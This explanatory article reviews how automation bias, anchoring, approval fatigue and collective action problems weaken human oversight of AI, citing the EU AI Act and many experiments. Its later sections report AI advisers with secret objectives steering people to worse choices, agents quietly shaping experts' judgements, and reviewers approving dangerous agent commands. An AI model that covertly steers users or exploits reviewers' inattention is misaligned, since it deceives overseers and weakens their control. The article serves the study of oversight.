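# How human cognitive biases and coordination failures limit human oversight of AI, and whether AI can correct them

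## What overseeing an AI system asks of people

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people set the goals of AI systems, check the systems' work and decide whether to build and release them. Developers, regulators and safety researchers rely on it more as AI systems take on longer and harder tasks. Oversight has two well-known weaknesses on the human side. People misjudge things in predictable ways, which psychologists call cognitive bias, and groups often end up with results that every member dislikes, which economists call a collective action problem. AI systems might help with both by checking people's reasoning or helping rivals reach agreements, but people would have to evaluate that help using the same judgement it is meant to correct.

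An overseer is anyone who does one of these jobs, whether a programmer reading AI-written code or a board approving a launch.

### Three jobs and one piece of software

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns the pharmacist when a prescribed dose is too high for a patient's kidneys. The hospital gives the work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own. The agent writes code, runs tests and fixes what fails.

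Someone first has to specify what the software should do. An instruction like "warn about dangerous doses" leaves open how far above the guideline a dose must be to count as dangerous, and what to do if the last kidney test is three weeks old. The agent will fill in whatever the specification leaves out. A low threshold produces so many warnings that pharmacists stop reading them, while a high one misses patients. Whoever writes the specification has to weigh these harms against each other, often from memory, and the most dramatic cases come to mind first.

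The agent then delivers four thousand lines of code, a summary and a set of tests, which all pass. A reviewer has to check this work. The tests are weaker evidence than they look because the agent wrote them too. If it mistook the units the laboratory uses for its results, the code and the tests can both contain that mistake. The reviewer chooses which files to open and when to stop looking, and those choices determine which faults can be found.

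Finally, somebody decides whether the software goes live. That person mostly has to weigh faults that nobody has found against the harm of carrying on without the software, and may have promised the wards a working system by spring. The company that trained the model inside the agent had already made a larger version of this decision when it chose to build the model and then to sell it, and the hospital had no say in either choice.

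### How people's comparisons train a model

Part of the specification also dates from before the hospital's order. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they let people show it by choosing between outputs. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Developers start with a model that already writes plausible text or code, and generate two answers to the same request. A person, the rater, picks the better one. Raters repeat this many thousands of times.
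2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices. It takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, and training adjusts it until the answers that raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers. In the usual version, if answers A and B score *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%.
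3. The first model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since training on the score alone tends to turn up strange answers that score well and are bad.

No person looks at most of the answers in the third step. The reward model scores them instead, and it was trained on the raters' choices, which may differ from what they would have chosen with more time or knowledge. If raters tend to pick code that comes with a confident summary, the reward model scores such code higher, and the trained model writes more confident summaries. Coding agents also learn from automatic signals, such as whether tests pass, but a person still has to choose the tests or trust whatever wrote them.

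*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the ways raters could introduce systematic error into training. It also describes the harder case in which the rater lacks knowledge that the model can draw on. A rater may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run at all. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge such work correctly, generally by reducing a hard question to easier ones that they can answer reliably. The hospital's reviewer cannot vouch for four thousand lines of code, but if a second AI system flags one line as treating pounds as kilograms, the reviewer can check whether it does. How well this works depends on how people use the help, and AISI lists as an open question whether raters tend to ignore an AI assistant or follow it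 uncritically.

### What counts as a bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard, such as accuracy, logic or the person's own considered aims. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) uses a similar definition, systematic deviations from standards of rationality in human thinking. Bias differs from random error because it is systematic. Suppose the hospital asks a hundred reviewers to estimate how many faults remain in the dose checker, and each estimate typically misses by 10, some too high and some too low. If the reviewers work independently, the average of their estimates will typically miss by about 1. If the passing tests have also reassured every reviewer, shifting each estimate down by 8, the average will be about 8 too low, however many reviewers the hospital adds.

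Ignorance and bad incentives are different problems from bias, and they need different remedies. A reviewer who doesn't know that one ward records weight in pounds will miss the fault in the code, but will catch it once a colleague mentions this. A reviewer whose pay depends on the number of approvals may see the fault and approve the code anyway, and a training course on bias won't change that incentive.

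The definition also depends on the standard used to judge the reviewer. A reviewer who rejects a lot of sound code is inaccurate, but may serve the hospital's aims very well if a missed fault does far more harm than a delay.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that researchers tend to see biases even where there are none, which he calls the "bias bias" (*The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, 2018). In his view, many supposed errors are shortcuts that work well in the settings where people normally use them. One example, which the economist Jason Collins quotes in a post on *The Behavioural Economics Guide 2016*, is a rule that classes customers as inactive if they have bought nothing for nine months. The rule ignores nearly all the available data, and it is likely to do well when the other data carry little weight, the sample is small and customers are erratic. Collins (2018)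 explains in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Rationality for Mortals* that people can also look overconfident because the experimenter's questions are an unrepresentative sample in which the usual cue fails. For example, someone who assumes that a capital is bigger than another city in the same country will usually be right, but will get many answers wrong in a quiz full of exceptions.

The objection is valid but limited. Anyone who calls an overseer biased should be able to name the standard and show what harm comes from departing from it. Trusting a reliable machine is often sensible. But Gigerenzer argues that a shortcut's value depends on its setting, and in *The power of heuristics* Collins quotes a concession that only some simple rules do well in any given environment. People who oversee AI are in a new environment. Reviewers have long taken tidy code and a clear explanation as signs of a careful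 programmer, which is reasonable when the programmer is human. An AI agent can produce both whether or not the program is right, and RLHF may have rewarded the tidiness directly, so the reviewer's shortcut now has many exceptions. Experience might teach reviewers which cues still work, but feedback on missed faults is slow, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it arrives.

### Failure without bias

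Better judgement would not fix everything. Suppose two companies sell competing coding agents to hospitals, and both know that three more months of testing would catch faults that would otherwise injure patients and bring lawsuits. If both test, each earns 8 units, and if neither does, each earns 4. If only one tests, it earns 2, while the other takes the contracts and earns 10.

Each company earns more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if the rival tests, and 4 instead of 2 if the rival doesn't. So both skip the tests and earn 4 each, when they could have earned 8 each if both had tested. Neither has misjudged anything, so more accurate forecasts wouldn't change their decisions. Changing the payoffs would help, for example through a legal duty to test, or an agreement that each company can trust the other to keep. Models of races between AI developers,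 and between states, build on the same structure.

### How the law relies on the overseer

The European Union's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the system's output. More precisely, automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or take no action when it gives none, despite available evidence to the contrary.

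These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use may present a risk of the kind the Act defines.

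These requirements cover an AI safety component in robot-assisted surgery, but probably not the hospital's coding agent, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview does not list writing software among the high-risk uses.

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act mentions. The drafting history barely explains the choice. Their main criticism is that the Act makes providers responsible for addressing this bias. Providers control the interface and the instructions, but tiredness, workload and the social setting also contribute to automation bias, and deployers have more control over those. A provider might do no more than print a warning, or it might overcorrect and design a system that pushes overseers to reject good outputs.

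Enforcement also looks difficult. One bad decision rarely proves a bias, and a court would need to know what the unbiased decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider counts it as fair if the selection rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's threshold. An overseer who lets the result stand may have deferred to the machine, or may have looked at the candidates and found the process fair. The provider's threshold does not determine whether the result is lawful under EU discrimination law.

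None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates for them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also softened a separate duty on staff training, so that providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but must take measures to support that understanding.

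Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Laux and Ruschemeier had wanted those standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on every relevant bias. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, since updated), the standards bodies had published one of the standards by October 2026, on quality management.

Article 14 covers systems in use, so it has little bearing on the decision to release a powerful general-purpose model. The EU has a code of practice for that, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the part on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. Providers have to allocate and fund four responsibilities (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and promote a "reasoned and balanced" approach to risk, but these requirements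 don't determine how well the people responsible will judge it.

The EU's privacy watchdog, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), is sceptical of oversight that exists only on paper. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out twelve assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed and illustrates each with a case.

| Assumption | Case against it |
| --- | --- |
| The system will stay within the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
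| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | 27 radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI suggestion was wrong |
| A decision with a human supervisor is not automated | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed an algorithm's reoffending scores |
| Operators have the authority to decide | An advisory group on England's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use |
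| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic system that pushed the nose down |
| Operators have workable means to override | Polish job-centre advisers had heavy workloads, and some managers discouraged overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, wrong advice with a simple explanation led to worse treatment choices |
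| Oversight can make up for a poor system | Many oncologists lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Operators know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a domestic-violence risk score |
| Operators are able to do it | A safety driver was watching television on a phone when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian |
| Operators have fitting intentions | Australian welfare staff, under volume targets, sent out automated debt notices without proper review |

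Most of these cases are failures that the EDPS chose as illustrations, so they don't show how often oversight succeeds. The Boeing case is arguably as much about engineering and limited training as about teamwork. Only the examples of the radiologists and the clinicians come from controlled studies.

The EDPS also adopts four conditions for effective oversight: a means to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Articles 14 and 26 formally address the first three, but do much less to address the fourth when an overseer's employer has other goals. The EDPS cites an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system built to reduce discrimination, and others from a system that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations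 than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

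## Automation bias and deference to AI advice

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, so they need to know what it looks like. The early research came from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist advised pilots facing a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. One quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine.

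People who rely on an automated system can make errors of commission, where they act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system gave no prompt. A pilot might make an error of omission by letting the aircraft drift off its planned altitude because the autopilot raises no alarm, even though the altimeter shows the drift. A pharmacist could do the same by dispensing an obviously excessive dose because a hospital's dose checker gave no warning. Lyell and colleagues measured both errors among 120 final-year medical students who prescribed drugs in a simulated system. On simple cases, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33% and commission errors by 66% compared with working without advice.

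An error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the system. Jovchevski and colleagues require that someone with the right expertise could, with proper effort, recognise the evidence as contradictory. A mistake by a reviewer given twenty minutes to check four thousand lines of code doesn't meet that condition, and whoever set the time limit is at fault. Following a system to protect oneself isn't automation bias either. In one survey, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well, but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of making a decision.

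### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without looking at the evidence against its advice, while in the strong form they look at that evidence and follow the system anyway. Getting people to look at the evidence can therefore correct only the weak form.

In one of their examples of the strong form, an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both alone and with AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the expert gave up an independent assessment for an AI recommendation that contradicted it. Switching improved 29 estimates and replaced 38 correct estimates with wrong ones.

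Perhaps those experts were being sensible. A split of 38 to 29 is close enough to even that chance could explain it, so they may have been deferring to a source about as good as themselves. Whether deference makes sense depends on who is right more often. Take a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. A doctor is right with probability *h* and an AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

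*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

which is above one half exactly when *a* is greater than *h*. If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 96%, the AI will be right in about 86% of their disagreements, and the doctor should usually give way. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50%, it will be right in only 20% of them.

So deference is a bias only when it exceeds what the system's actual reliability justifies. Jovchevski and colleagues give roughly this answer to the objection. In their view, low confidence doesn't excuse the overseer. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers. However unsure the officer feels, that knowledge is a reason to doubt the system's score for a gig worker. This standard is demanding because it requires overseers to know how reliable the system is on the case in front of them, and often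 they have only the developer's overall figure.

A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues gives clearer evidence of the strong form. Players studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

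Anchoring is a different effect, in which people who see a number before making an estimate tend to estimate close to it, even if they have no particular reason to trust its source. An AI's suggestion can therefore shift a person's judgement towards it just because they saw it first.

### When the AI is demonstrably wrong

An experiment on grading comes close to separating the two effects. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the teachers could see that the score was wrong. The score was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the work deserved 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the work deserved 2. The researchers randomly told each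 teacher that the score came from either a colleague or an AI system. The teachers then gave their own score.

In the harsh version, teachers who thought the 5 came from a colleague gave grades that were 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.6 points for those who thought it came from an AI. Most of this error occurred even without the AI label, and anchoring probably explains a good part of it, though the study had no group that graded without a proposed score. The AI label added 0.2 points, or about 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties raises the difference to 0.3 points, which is the source of the widely quoted 22%. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

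The 22% figure describes how far the final marks were from the fair one. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an account from one of the universities involved, gives the figure in the same sentence as a lower likelihood of correction, so it could easily be mistaken for 22% fewer corrections. The experiment compared trust in an AI with trust in a colleague, although the account's headline is about whether people trust algorithms more than their own judgement.

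Goulas and colleagues suggest that the result occurs because teachers take strictness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is mixed. In their mediation analysis, a higher opinion of the AI's ability accounts for most of the effect, yet teachers on average rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions. The effect was clearest among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

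The effects are much larger when the correct answer is harder to see. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports figures for the 27 radiologists whom the EDPS mentions. They read ten mammograms with correct suggestions, to establish the system's credibility, and then forty more, of which twelve had wrong suggestions. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The system was simulated and wrong in 30% of the later cases, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic. They do suggest that experience gives some protection against wrong advice, but not enough. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of AI that detects collapsed lungs, reports that inexperienced readers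 also tend to gain the most from correct advice, so withholding AI from them would forgo those gains.

The radiologists dealt with scattered errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice a system breaking down. Schlicker and colleagues call their 48 participants physicians, although 38% were final-year medical students. The participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand. These were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

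Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were two possible answers, and in the last block the AI always gave the wrong one, so participants went along with the AI 42% of the time.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their minds. Designers call this cognitive forcing, and it is a popular remedy on the theory that people who have already thought about a case can use the AI's answer to update their view without being anchored by it. Here it made no difference overall, and it may have done harm in the last block, where participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of those who decided first had not become less accurate, but in that block, every switch to the AI's answer replaced a right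 answer with a wrong one. This looks like the strong form of automation bias, and is what one would expect if deciding first mainly helps people who would otherwise not have considered the case themselves.

Deferring to the system would have been reasonable if it really had been 96% accurate, but participants could have discovered that it wasn't from how often they disagreed with it. Someone who classifies 80% of heart sounds correctly should disagree with a 96% accurate system on about two sounds in ten, and with one that is always wrong on about eight in ten. Yet only 12.5% of participants reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did when asked directly about changes.

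This seems to have happened because participants took the growing disagreement as a sign that they themselves were getting worse. In the group that decided first, confidence in the initial answers fell from block to block although accuracy stayed level, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative. The blocks always came in the same order, and the sudden collapse to zero is unlike most real malfunctions. A slower or patchier decline would presumably be harder to notice.

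Training doesn't eliminate automation bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. The researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for half of the physicians, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

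### Whether warnings help

A warning is the easiest remedy to provide, and Laux and Ruschemeier feared that some providers would do nothing more. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings in three experiments. Participants judged whether pictures of made-up tissue samples had more dark or light cells, which told them whether the imaginary patient was ill. A simulated AI labelled the first 60 samples, getting 50 right and ten wrong. The ten it got wrong all had the same narrow 60-to-40 split between the colours. Participants then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

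The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample the AI always got wrong. The rates for experiment 2 are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI went off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
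| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | about 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute's first two experiments look encouraging. In experiment 1, only the group that read about the 20% error rate did significantly better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the error rate works better than stating the equivalent accuracy, but the difference between the groups given these two figures was not statistically significant.

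Experiment 3 used the same warning as experiment 2, but the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Both groups with AI got about a third of these samples wrong, while people working alone got 4% wrong. After the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, but the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute interpret this as the warning protecting people from absorbing the AI's bias. However, the warned and unwarned groups still did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence for lasting protection is weak.

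Ignorance of the AI's mistakes can't explain these errors. More than 80% of the participants in experiment 3 who had used the AI said they had noticed mistakes, and this group estimated the AI's error rate at about 20% on average, close to the true 17%. A general warning told them something they could work out for themselves, but not which recommendations to doubt. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that systems should give cues such as how uncertain a recommendation is. Such cues would direct attention to particular cases, but not to those where the system is wrong and shows little uncertainty.

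*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) found that physicians also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions, although doctors have more experience and more at stake than the volunteers, who were doing an artificial task.

### Choices with no single right answer

The person who specified the hospital's dose checker had to choose how many unnecessary warnings to accept for each extra dangerous dose it caught. Several answers would be defensible, so nobody could later show that an AI's suggestion was wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of decisions like this, in which the company used its own coding agent, Claude Code.

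In their paper *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe how 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data for a fictional farming cooperative. Causal inference means estimating the effect of something, often from non-experimental data. The analysts had to estimate how much a voluntary advisory service had raised farms' productivity, and recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board had said that the service needed to raise productivity by about 3–4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

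Each analyst had to make four methodological choices. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists some of the options. Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. They could estimate the effect by comparing the farms' results directly, adjusting for other differences between them, or by using difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group of farms changed over time.

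A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each of these choices and for the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, explains that the agent received its positions through hidden instructions. These also told it to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had begun.

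On the four methodological choices, the analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the expected figure would have been 50%, because coin flips determined which option it favoured. This means an analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. Some analysts may have had no preference, but that can't be the whole explanation, because those who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably weakened the effect.

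Afterwards the analysts could mostly recall what they had decided, and over half felt they had contributed more to the recommendation than the agent had. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They may still have known that it influenced them, since people can reasonably be persuaded by a good argument without saying where they heard it. But someone reading the explanations would have had little chance of spotting the agent's role.

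The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it (*p* = 0.069), but the true effect could plausibly be anything from about zero to 35 points. Each analyst made only one recommendation, so there was less data than for the four methodological choices. It is also unclear whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate (23 points, *p* = 0.110).

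The agent may have had more influence on the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the options it favoured on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. One possible explanation is that the choice of method moved the estimate above or below the board's threshold, and the analyst then made the recommendation that the estimate supported. An overseer who keeps the final decision but leaves the analysis to an agent may therefore have less control than it seems.

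IT之家 reports that, in the same trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. But the coin flips decided only which options the agent favoured, not who used an agent. People who chose to work without one may have differed in skill, patience or familiarity with the tools, and any of these could account for part of the gap. A gap that large may well reflect a real benefit, but the trial can't show how large the benefit is.

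#### Is it an error to follow a coin flip?

The analysts did not show automation bias as defined at the start of this section. Both options were defensible, so no available evidence showed that the agent's advice was wrong. A single analyst who follows that advice loses no accuracy and saves time.

If yield per hectare favours the service and yield per unit of cost doesn't, the cooperative's board should know that the answer depends on which measure it cares about. In the trial, a coin flip usually settled that choice instead. The board would have received one estimate with sensible reasons for the method, and would probably have assumed that an expert had weighed the alternatives.

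When many teams use the same model, their agreement also becomes weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose ten teams study the same question and each has to choose between two equally good methods. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten pick the same one is about 0.2%, so unanimity would suggest that the method is clearly better. If they all use a model that favours one method, and each team has an 86% chance of following it, the chance of unanimity rises to about 22%, and on average between eight and nine teams will choose the favoured method. An outsider would see a near-consensus among experts and could easily mistake one model's default for ten separate judgements. IT之家 reports that the researchers also warn of false consensus, including in AI safety reviews, which use several reviewers to get independent judgements.

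The researchers suggest that agents should present the best case for both options, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Asking first might not be enough, given the results of the heart-sound trial and the analysts in this trial who switched after taking a side. Presenting both cases seems more promising, because the user at least learns that there is a choice to make.

Unlike Anthropic's agent, which had to argue honestly, some AI advisers in an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues had a secret objective of steering people towards a worse option (described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). The 233 participants considered everyday problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. The secretly misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five-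 to eightfold. How helpful an adviser feels is evidently a poor test of its aims, since on the financial decisions 87% and 79% of participants still called the two misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 98% for a neutral one.

Expertise may help more when there are real mistakes to find. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals complete a company's data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and so finished less. With only 20 participants, this evidence is suggestive at best, but it fits the finding that experience gave radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions.

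### Ignoring good advice

Experiments that plant errors in AI advice are good at detecting too much trust but bad at detecting too little, which other research finds plenty of. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work on algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still outperforms them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, includes some studies that describe clinicians accepting wrong recommendations and others that describe clinicians dismissing alerts. In some studies, trust collapsed after an error even though the system was performing as well as expected.

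*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment adjusted their judgements less than the AI's predictions warranted, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. They also made less effort when the AI was confident. People can therefore give an AI too little weight overall and still check less when it sounds sure, which makes them more likely to miss its confident mistakes.

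Both problems appear even among the doctors in the heart-sound trial. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time and the participants who had its help were right 81%, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, covers 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains. The combination usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better.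 Vicente and Matute note that explanations from the AI made no significant difference to how well the teams did.

Those experiments used much weaker systems than today's, so their averages are mostly of historical interest. But a human decision-maker tended to lower accuracy on tasks where the AI outperformed people, and this pattern may matter more now that AI outperforms people on many more tasks. The first block of the heart-sound trial fits this pattern. Agarwal and colleagues therefore study policies under which an AI decides some cases alone and only assists people with others.

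Rarely disagreeing with an AI system makes sense if the aim is to get as many cases right as possible. But an overseer is also there to catch the system's failures, and a person who almost never disagrees with it may be poorly prepared to do that. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants did no better than the AI alone while it worked well, and did worse than a person alone once it began to fail. They suggest giving part of the job to hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across many patients and may notice a malfunction that a busy doctor, seeing one case at a time, would take for their own mistake.

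## Approval fatigue and the loss of skill

Most experiments on following wrong advice last no more than one session, but people who review the work of AI agents do it for months. Two slower processes can make them worse at it. One is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The other is deskilling, in which people lose the ability to do a task, and so to check it, because a system now does the work that kept them in practice.

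Automation bias doesn't require such a history and can appear in someone's first decision with a new system. Rest should help a fatigued reviewer catch mistakes again, at least for a while, but it won't help a deskilled reviewer, who no longer recognises them. Someone who is rested and skilled may still show the strong form of automation bias and defer to the system despite contrary evidence. The weak form overlaps with fatigue, since a reviewer who has stopped reading will follow the agent regardless of what is on the screen.

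### Rare errors and constant requests

Suppose a reviewer handles 200 requests a day from AI agents, 250 days a year, and 1 request in 500 is harmful. That makes 50,000 requests a year, 100 of them harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests lets 10 through, but that number rises to 60 if the catch rate falls to 40%.

The reviewer may not notice the difference, which is one extra miss a week. Harmful actions turn up only about twice a week, so someone who approved everything unread would still be right 99.8% of the time. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that research on vigilance has long found that people detect a smaller share of signals when the signals are rarer and the longer they watch.

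Some of that decline can be sensible. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell harmful actions from safe ones and how much evidence they require before objecting. If a share *p* of actions is harmful, a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost should reject an action when

P(evidence | harmful) / P(evidence | safe) > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a needless stop / cost of a miss)

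With *p* at 1 in 500, the first factor on the right is 499. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless stop, stopping an action requires evidence about 50 times more likely if the action is harmful than if it is safe, and a sensible reviewer will approve nearly everything. If a miss is a thousand times as bad, the threshold drops to about one half, and the reviewer should stop anything that looks even slightly odd. Fatigue is different because a reviewer who has stopped reading has no evidence to weigh.

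Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent in a test environment, and partway through each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer in the example would let through 83 of the year's 100 harmful actions at the early rate and 95 at the later one.

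The testers weren't risking their own files, so developers at work would presumably do better. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start. But even early in a session, people missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Some testers may already have had the habit of approving prompts automatically, and others may not have understood the commands. People did better in a randomised experiment on permission settings, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), though those who approved actions one by one still let through 96 of the 238 actions that overstepped the agent's task.

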